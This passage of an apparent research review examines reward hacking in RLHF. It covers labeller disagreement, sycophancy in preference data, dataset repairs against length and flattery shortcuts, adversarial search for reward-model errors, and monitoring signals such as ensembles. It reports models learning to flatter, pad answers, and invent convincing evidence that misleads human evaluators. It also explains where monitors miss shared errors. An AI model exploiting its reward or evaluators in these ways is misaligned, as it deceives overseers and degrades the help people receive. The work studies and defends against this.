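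The study reports that removing inconsistent labellers changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but its detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the labellers. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The verdicts came from repeated samples of five labellers. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two counts.

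This result also rests on a different measure of inconsistency, which divides the variance of a labeller's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated or reworded requests. Someone who gives a harm rating of 10 to a question about avoiding household dangers and 90 to a request for ways to hurt oneself counts as less consistent than someone who rates both at 80. The measure may therefore penalise labellers who pay attention to the specific request. This could help explain why the "consistent" labellers gave higher harm ratings. Filtering labellers by this measure might also produce a reward model that favours refusing whole topics.

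These are ratings of requests, not choices between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a policy or measure reward hacking, and they leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### One split vote, three treatments

Suppose ten labellers compare a short answer, A, with a detailed one, B, and six prefer A.

A majority vote records a win for A, just as it would if all ten labellers had chosen it. Training then pushes A's score above B's until regularisation stops the gap from growing, for example at 3 points, which corresponds to a 95% preference for A.

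A *soft label* records the 60% vote for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a reward difference of 0.41. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often and the KL coefficient β is 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the vote. With majority labels it would give A 95% of the time. But if β is 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time even with the soft label. Strong optimisation can therefore remove most of the minority's view from the policy even when the reward model preserves it.

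*A distribution of scores* gives each response both a mean μ and a spread σ, which is the standard deviation of its score across labellers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fit such distributions to comparisons with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% preference requires the quantity in the outer brackets to be 0.25. If both spreads are 1, A's mean is 0.36 above B's. If A divides people more, with a spread of 3, its mean must be 0.80 above B's to produce the same vote. The reward model therefore has to learn the spreads from many comparisons.

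A developer can then optimise a low quantile of each distribution instead of its mean. If A has a spread of 3, and B has a spread of 1 and a mean of 0, the 1% quantile is −6.2 for A and −2.3 for B. This cautious rule chooses B because some labellers may dislike A intensely, even though most preferred it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This rule takes little account of how strongly each labeller prefers one response to another.

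Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks users of a college admissions chatbot for feedback, where most of these users come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of them find information about grants for poorer students a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at 20. Including the information has an average value of 3.2, yet users prefer the response without it in four comparisons out of five. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Under a Borda count, labellers may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

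The researchers tested their method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained reward models on both halves without indicating which goal each label reflected. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the unsafe response above the safe one 25% of the time. Ranking responses by a low quantile of a distributional model's scores reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the low quantile, the distributional model did worse than the standard one, at 32%. The low quantile therefore made the reward model harder to exploit in one known way, but the researchers did not train a policy against it.

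Natural disagreement is harder to learn than a conflict between two sets of instructions. When *Diverging Preferences* applied a reward model of this kind to its two datasets, accuracy was only 53 to 57% and the AUROC for identifying pairs that divided labellers was 0.55 to 0.57. A revised version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, matched the accuracy of standard reward models and raised the AUROC to 0.58 to 0.62. The highest AUROC, 0.65, came from a model that predicted how many labellers would give each score from 1 to 5.

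Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the spread of predicted scores represents disagreement among labellers, not a lack of data. A response unlike anything in the dataset could receive a high mean score and a small spread. Optimising a low quantile would then not stop a policy from exploiting it.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

The argument for removing disputed labels is that a reward model should not learn from careless labelling. Some evidence on reward hacking supports this, because the gold score fell late in training in the earlier experiment with 30% of labels flipped. But those flips were artificial, so they show what happens if disagreement is random error. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 does not look random.

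The argument for keeping disputed labels is that they carry information about what different people want and about faults that only some people notice, but there is no comparable evidence for it. Distributional reward models can identify some pairs that labellers disagree on and avoid some unsafe rankings, but none of these studies tested whether a policy trained with such a model overoptimises later or less.

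Developers who show some items to the same labeller twice can treat consistent and inconsistent dissent differently. If a labeller picks B against the majority both times, that is better evidence of a real preference, or of a fault the majority missed, than a single vote. If the labeller switches to A the second time, the vote for B was probably noise. A filter that removes every label that disagrees with the majority would discard the vote for B in both cases.

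### When labellers share an error

Labellers can agree often because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. If two labellers each make mistakes on a random 20% of comparisons, independently, they agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). If both are wrong on the same 20%, they agree on every comparison. Shared error therefore raises measured agreement. Repeating comparisons can also fail to reveal it, because a labeller who reliably prefers flattery gives the same answer twice. To find shared error, developers need a standard from outside the labeller pool, such as known correct answers or the judgements of experts with more time.

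Favouring flattery is the best-studied candidate for an error that labellers share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in existing preference data that labellers were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. Optimising against the reward models sometimes made responses less truthful and more sycophantic, so this study, unlike those of disagreement, provides evidence about reward hacking itself.

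Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. It also classified the user's claims, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

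| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that labellers teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They also note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, labellers can have good reasons to prefer agreement, and their choices can still teach a reward model to associate agreement with quality.

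Excluding ties, labellers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, close to the 60% bias that strong optimisation greatly amplified in the earlier derivation. Not all of the resulting increase in agreement would be harmful, because agreeing with the user is often appropriate. The 23-point gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because those users needed correcting.

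### Whether training makes labellers less accurate

A policy might learn errors that are harder for people to see, which would make the labels in later rounds less accurate just when the developer relies on them most. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, and 10 students who had ten minutes to check a program. Wen and colleagues trained language models of about 7 billion parameters against three rewards and compared the evaluators' verdicts with the correct ones before and after training.

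| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on a similar task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the three set-ups, 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators made more errors, so a few gullible people do not explain the decline in accuracy. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote less readable code that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

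These figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the three set-ups, reran it and found no support for the original claims. In the LessWrong version, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

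The increase in error rates after training is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is contested. The error rates before training are more reliable if, as the critique suggests, the bugs were in the RLHF set-up. On the reading task, evaluators chose between two possible answers and were wrong more than 40% of the time, even though Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so giving labellers more time for hard comparisons is one way to reduce an error they share, though it would produce fewer labels.

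### Who does the labelling

If one group of labellers shares a misconception that another group lacks, recruiting from both makes the error visible as disagreement between them. PRISM makes such differences easier to study because it records each person's scores separately. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed for studying diverse values, labellers from five countries choose the best of four responses.

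Community Alignment's result is encouraging because it is almost neutral on agreement. Even with ties excluded, its labellers preferred the more agreeable response only about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the two other datasets. But the datasets differed in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their labellers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's labellers may have been thinking more explicitly about values, whereas users of Chatbot Arena picked the response they liked. They recommend representative pools of labellers and checks on how the data reward agreement with different kinds of claim. They did not train a policy on each of the three datasets to test whether the less biased one leads to less sycophancy.

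Balancing a pool by demographic group may also miss much of the disagreement between labellers. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Together, labellers' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Li and colleagues note that their design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation was between requests. Still, two people of the same age, education and politics can differ widely in their judgements, so a developer who wants varied opinions has to measure opinions as well as demographics.

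The benefit of a varied pool also depends on how the developer combines the labels. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers share a misconception and prefer a response that repeats it, while the other 30 recognise the mistake. A majority vote gives the same label as it would if all 100 were mistaken. A soft label reduces the false response's advantage to 0.85 points. With individual records, the developer could also ask an expert to review the comparisons on which the two groups differ.

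## Trials of repairing datasets against known shortcuts

A developer who knows that a reward model overvalues length, list formatting or flattery can add comparisons in which the preferred response is shorter, has no lists or is less flattering, because more labels of the usual kind would only reinforce the shortcut.

### How a preference for length reaches the policy

Length is an early and well-documented shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in three datasets, and in each the longer response won slightly more often. Reward models trained on these labels favoured length far more strongly, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with response length. Policies with 7 billion parameters, trained against these reward models with PPO, then wrote longer answers.

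To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the gain came from responses getting longer. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

| Dataset and source of labels | Average length before → after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain within length groups | Win rate over starting policy, reward model | Win rate over starting policy, length formula |
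|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human labellers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack, user upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that does not explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave longer answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. If so, length is partly a sign of quality, which makes its influence harder to remove cleanly.

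Their simplest repair balanced the data so that, at any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), so balancing the data does not guarantee that a reward model's scores will be independent of length.

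The fall in accuracy on WebGPT does not show that the repair failed. The held-out labels have the same preference for length as the training labels, so a reward model that does not use length as a cue scores lower on them.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Counting features in existing data cannot separate a feature from whatever usually accompanies it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate its length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The two rewrites formed the pair, so the rewriter's style could not explain a difference in score. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and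 three language-model judges.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list structure. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of those pairs, and people usually preferred it too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models. When only one of two responses was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can produce such lopsided choices without exaggerating these mild imbalances. If it learned exactly the 65.5% preference, it would give structure an extra 0.64 points, and the structured version would score higher in every pair where nothing else differed. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it would choose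 the structured version in each of those pairs.

Their repair adds pairs in which the exaggerated version loses, then fine-tunes the reward model on them. Average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. The repair needs a human check for each feature, because pairs in which lists always lose would teach the reward model to reject a format people often want.

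*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found similarly modest gains from fine-tuning. Lawyers prepared sound answers to legal questions, and a language model rewrote each with one flaw, such as a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The researchers mixed about 160 of these pairs with five times as many ordinary comparisons and fine-tuned eight reward models. The share of correct rankings rose by 2 to 17 points, about 7 on average, on the kinds of flaw that each model had handled worst. Directly editing the reward model's final layer to make it less sensitive to the same flaws raised the share by 21 points. A few targeted pairs may therefore contain more information than ordinary fine-tuning extracts from them.

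All these results concern the reward model's choices, so they leave open how a policy would respond to the repair.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

A developer cannot write counterexamples for a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this problem by reusing the dataset's own responses. Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the labeller preferred an answer in bold type to a plain one. The method works as follows:

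1. Pick two other prompts at random, say one about tax and one about football, and borrow the winning and losing responses to each.
2. Pair both egg answers with all four borrowed responses, and record the egg answer as the winner in all eight pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed responses with one another under the egg prompt, and record all six pairs as ties.
4. Use the existing reward model to predict the new labels, and keep only the pairs on which its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.

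A bold tax answer that won its original comparison loses to the plain egg answer and ties with a plain football answer in the added pairs. In these pairs, neither bold type nor any other feature that a response keeps when it moves to a new prompt predicts the winner. In the original data, about 60% of winning responses were longer than the losing ones. Adding eight comparisons in which length is irrelevant for each original comparison would bring that figure down to 51%. The filter probably lowers it further, because it keeps the pairs where a shortcut misled the reward model. After filtering, winners were slightly shorter than losers on average.

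The filter keeps pairs that the noise filters described earlier would discard as mislabelled. This is safer here because the labels come from the rules rather than a hurried labeller. The dataset grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. To test the effect on policies, Liu and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-N sampling and for choosing DPO training pairs. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, before and after a statistical adjustment for length. ODIN is an earlier method that removes only the effect of length from the reward.

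| Optimisation | Reward model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | Repaired | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | Repaired | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
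| DPO | Repaired | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

After DPO, the repaired reward model gained 19 points on the adjusted measure but only 2 on the raw one, so it mainly achieved similar win rates with much shorter answers. ODIN achieved 15 of those 19 points by correcting length alone. The best-of-64 result is stronger evidence that features other than length mattered, because the repaired model also gained 5 points on the raw measure while choosing much shorter responses. The ties contributed little, since the adjusted win rate after DPO was still 51.7% without them.

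Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of winning responses before training. When they later added the same opening to random candidates, best-of-N selected those candidates less often with the repaired reward model than with the ordinary one. The method used no information about this shortcut, so the result supports the claim that it can handle shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

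Their proof concludes that the added pairs remove the influence of such features, but the data do not guarantee this. A reward model could fit the added pairs by learning to check relevance first and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. However, the shorter answers in the table suggest that the correction carried over to relevant pairs, at least for length.

Agreement with the user is a harder case because whether "Yes, you're right" endorses a mistake depends on the prompt. A sycophantic response stops being sycophantic when it is paired with another prompt. Under *RRM*'s definitions, agreement is part of how well a response fits its prompt, so the method is not designed to remove it.

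### Changing the qualities that should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that combines borrowed prompts with rewritten responses. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide a comparison, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, with the better version as the winner.

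Rewriting can introduce a new shortcut. A more accurate answer to a medical question may also be longer, so training on the new pair could again teach the reward model to favour length. The method therefore places the same two answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to predict that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Medical accuracy is irrelevant to the new question, but one answer is still longer, so the reward model has to learn not to reward length alone. Srivastava and colleagues do the same with the original pairs and, like *RRM*, keep the new pairs that are difficult for a baseline reward model.

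They also prove, under idealised assumptions, that the number of rewritten pairs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. This would explain how a method can ignore features nobody has listed. But the proof requires that changing a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant feature, which isn't true of the medical answer above.

On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 81.2% with ordinary data, 82.5% with *RRM*'s method and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the improvement came from safety and reasoning. A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters responses in ways that should not change their ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 alterations. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for *RRM*'s method, so much of its lead on the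 altered responses reflects its higher initial accuracy.

The evidence on optimisation comes from best-of-N. With GPT-4 as judge and N at 4, responses chosen by Crome won 28% of comparisons against those chosen by the ordinary reward model and lost 14%. When N was 32, they won 45% and lost 22%. The gap widened because there were fewer ties. At every N, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so its advantage was steady but did not grow as the search for high scores intensified. Best-of-32 also reaches a divergence of only 2.5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments went up to 10, so the ordinary reward model may not have begun to fail badly.

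The safety results were more encouraging. On harmful prompts, best-of-N selection with Crome produced fewer unsafe answers than selection with the other reward models, and its advantage increased with N. Harmless requests were refused about as often with Crome as with the others.

### Searching for wrongly scored responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to find the reward model's mistakes. The search requires two reward models, a target and a checker. A response must first score above the starting policy's average on the target. The searching policy then earns

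target score − λ × checker score,

where λ is between 8 and 12 in the experiments. Suppose both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A good response with a score of 2 from both models earns −18 when λ is 10. A response that the target scores at 0.5 and the checker at −3 earns 30.5. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the searching policy towards responses that the target likes and the checker thinks are terrible.

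This search found failures in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79 to 100% of the attacks succeeded.

The researchers pair each bad response with an ordinary one from the starting policy that the target scores above average. They record the ordinary response as the winner, so no person has to label the pair. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, possibly because the bad responses were too similar.

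RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the policy trained with the repaired reward model stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the best gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary data, but the score declined much less afterwards. Among these repairs, this is the clearest evidence that targeted data can delay overoptimisation. These results also fit the earlier example in which one misjudged response in a million ruined a policy, because correcting an error that rare would barely affect average accuracy.

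Bukharin and colleagues also tested *RRM*'s method in full policy training. Training was more stable than with ordinary data but less stable than with adversarial pairs. This result is valuable because the original *RRM* experiments did not follow a policy through overoptimisation.

Like the ensembles described earlier, the search depends on disagreement between reward models, so it can miss errors they share. For example, a padded answer that both models score highly does not count as a successful attack. Adversarial pairs are therefore better suited to fixing gaps in coverage than to correcting systematic label bias. The method also uses more compute, with two rounds taking 672 GPU hours compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

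### A retraining test that did not prevent reward hacking

The adversarial method looks for errors before policy training. Baldo and colleagues instead collected the exploits that a policy found during training and tested whether a reward model retrained on them would resist reward hacking. They used the clinical counselling task described earlier. The policy was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, and each run lasted 200 steps with 512 replies per step.

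The outside measure was MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks with 50 simulated patients. A language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, such as clinical accuracy and the quality of the relationship with the patient. For the original runs, two other language models rated the same conversations, and their ratings showed the same decline late in training.

An earlier run, which penalised exploits as they appeared, had produced a list of 20 undesirable counsellor behaviours, such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length before asking anything. In each new pair for the retraining data, the preferred reply had to show none of these behaviours and score in the top quarter according to the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but showed at least one of the behaviours. The researchers added about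 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. As with the old model, a policy trained on the new one improved on MindEval at first, then declined while its reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

The flat accuracy is weak evidence of whether the repair worked, since the adversarial pairs also changed accuracy by less than a point. Testing accuracy on new pairs that differed only in the 20 behaviours would have been more useful. Without that test, it is unclear whether the retrained reward model learned to reject those behaviours and then met new exploits, or never learned to reject them properly.

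The researchers report that the exploits found with the new reward model were mostly different, but at least six of the 15 entries on the new list closely match entries on the old one. These include stacked questions, questions with a menu of answers, long restatements and unrequested explanations of clinical reasoning. The new list also comes from a run in which penalties were active, so some behaviours may have appeared because the penalties had suppressed others. The list therefore doesn't show exactly what a policy would exploit under the new reward model alone.

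Some entries do suggest that the new pairs had an effect. Most of the original 20 behaviours made replies longer, but the new list includes curt replies such as "Night.", so the retrained reward model may have overcorrected towards brevity.

The choice of preferred replies could also have weakened the repair. They came from policies in training and were chosen only if the original reward model scored them highly. If that model overvalued some behaviour missing from the list, the selection would favour replies that showed it, and the new labels would reinforce it. Bukharin and colleagues also used the target reward model to choose preferred responses, but drew them from the starting policy, which had not yet learned any exploits. No psychologist judged the new pairs in the counselling test.

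### Can both results be right?

The positive trials and the counselling test measure different outcomes. *RRM* and Crome improved results under moderate optimisation, and a policy in the counselling test also improved before it declined. Adversarial pairs kept training useful for two or three times as long, but not necessarily indefinitely. A repair could therefore delay overoptimisation without preventing a decline by step 200.

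The errors were also different. Gibberish in the middle of an answer is always a fault, so a single pair can label it as bad. Many of the counselling behaviours, like the opening "Okay" described earlier, are faults only when repeated, so pairwise labels are poorly suited to correcting them. The earlier derivation for biased labels also implies that correcting 20 features leaves an unlisted feature growing as fast as before.

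The counselling result also rests on one task and one round of retraining, whereas the adversarial method needed two rounds before its search failed. A fair comparison would use the same policy, prompts and starting data for every repair:

- One reward model would get 15,000 pairs aimed at known exploits, and another would get 15,000 ordinary pairs, to show whether any benefit came from the targeting or from having 50% more data.
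- Psychologists would choose the preferred replies in half of the targeted pairs, and the original reward model would choose them in the other half, with a separate reward model trained on each.
- After each policy run, without penalties, the researchers would add pairs for the newest exploits and repeat the process for several rounds and random seeds.

The main result would be the number of steps before MindEval scores start to fall. If that number rises with each targeted round, the counselling test stopped too early. If it stays the same while new exploits replace the old ones, Baldo and colleagues' explanation is right. If the old exploits persist, the problem lies in how the reward model learns from the new pairs.

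## Studies of monitoring signals during training

Fixing a preference dataset cannot prevent every exploit, so developers also need to detect reward hacking during training. A monitoring signal helps only if it changes before quality has fallen far, raises few false alarms, and leads the developer to act, for example by stopping training, asking people to label the suspicious responses, or changing the reward. A signal that separates hacked responses from ordinary ones can detect reward hacking, but showing that monitoring reduces hacking requires evidence that acting on the signal produced a better policy.

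### Rare exploits and false alarms

Exploits are rare when they first appear, so alarms are least reliable early in training. Suppose a detector gives every response a suspicion score, and a hacked response outscores an ordinary one 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.90). If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary responses catches 57% of hacked ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 responses.

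| Share of responses hacked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57 | 495 | 10% |
| 10% | 570 | 450 | 56% |
| 30% | 1,700 | 350 | 83% |

A developer can also watch the overall share of flagged responses. When 1% of responses are hacked, this share rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. With 512 responses per training step, distinguishing that rise from chance at two standard errors would take about 14 steps. When 10% are hacked, one step is enough.

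False alarms also matter more when the detector triggers an automatic penalty, because the penalty applies to every ordinary response flagged by mistake, whereas human labellers can dismiss false alarms on review.

### Distance from the starting policy and reward scores

Tracking the KL divergence takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes the required probabilities. However, the KL divergence does not show whether the policy has improved, because a policy may move as far from the starting policy by learning to invent facts as by learning to check them.

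A KL divergence penalty can reduce reward hacking, with some loss of quality. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with its starting version throughout training. Without a penalty, the win rate fell markedly late in training. A KL penalty made training more stable but limited how much the policies improved.

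Reward scores are just as easy to track, but training is designed to raise their average, so a rise doesn't show that quality has improved. In Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, the policy trained on the reward model alone ended with a higher average score than one trained with extra penalties (12.19 against 10.93) but wrote worse stories according to the outside benchmark. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, a method that works only in simulations.

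Individual reward scores are also weak evidence of hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the raw reward score identified hacked responses and found an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.72 in three settings.

### A second reward model as a check

Splitting the preference data in two gives a developer a rough substitute for a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bai and colleagues (2022), who built HH-RLHF, trained one reward model on each part. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is evidence about detecting reward hacking with human labels, since the second reward model did not influence training.

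The gap reveals errors that the two reward models don't share. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality, a bias that both models learned from the labellers, and an error of its own. Let these vary independently across responses, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. When optimisation raises the driver's score by one point, the average changes are

second reward model: (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75 points

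true quality: 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 points.

Judging by the gap, a quarter of the improvement appears to be false, but the actual share is half. If the labellers' bias were the only error, there would be no gap.

Under the theoretical limit described earlier, holding back half of 300,000 comparisons for this check lowers the achievable gain by only about 3%.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out another reason the gap may understate reward hacking. Bai and colleagues built both reward models on language models with the same pretraining data, so the two may make similar mistakes even on responses that no labeller has judged.

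### Why members of an ensemble share errors

An ensemble uses several reward models, and disagreement among them can serve as a warning of reward hacking. To study this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks, writing summaries and acting as a helpful assistant, used human preference labels.

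Held-out accuracy hardly varied among the 25 reward models, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on these two tasks. Yet two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses first among 16 candidates more than half the time. Disagreement can therefore reveal differences that held-out accuracy misses. On summaries, the reward models' rankings also agreed less as reinforcement learning continued, especially under a weak KL penalty.

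Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between reward models, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the scores each model gives. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a preference pair add up to roughly zero.

To reduce reward hacking, researchers used the combined scores of reward model ensembles as the reward. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same labels. In best-of-N selection on summaries with the largest reward models, ensembles of five models with different pretraining beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores fell least often with ensembles that had different pretraining. PaLM 2, a language model that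 had not seen the labels, found more reward hacking than the judge did.

All the ensemble members still rewarded some of the same exploits. In the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were in list format, so there was no bias towards lists to remove from the labels. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of responses were in list format, whether the model was trained against the full ensemble or against any one of three individual members. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the source.

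Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models learn from short summaries that a little extra detail is worth 0.3 points. If all five extend this trend to much longer summaries, they will give those summaries high scores, and their agreement will make the scores look reliable.

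Ensembles that need less compute may be more prone to this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that put several output layers on one shared network and others that train small add-on modules known as LoRA. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. But in both designs the members share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining gave the most useful variety.

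### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

Before a reward model computes a score, it converts the response into a list of numbers, its internal representation. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier paper from Miao's group, uses an information bottleneck, which trains this representation to predict the labellers' choices while discarding other information about the response. To compute its monitoring signal, the Cluster Separation Index, the paper groups the trained policy's responses in this representation and compares each group's centre with the nearest response from the starting policy.

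In 2025, Miao and colleagues introduced a measure with a statistical threshold. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction. For example, if the representation has two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a response that differs from the average by 0.5 in only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a distance of 5.

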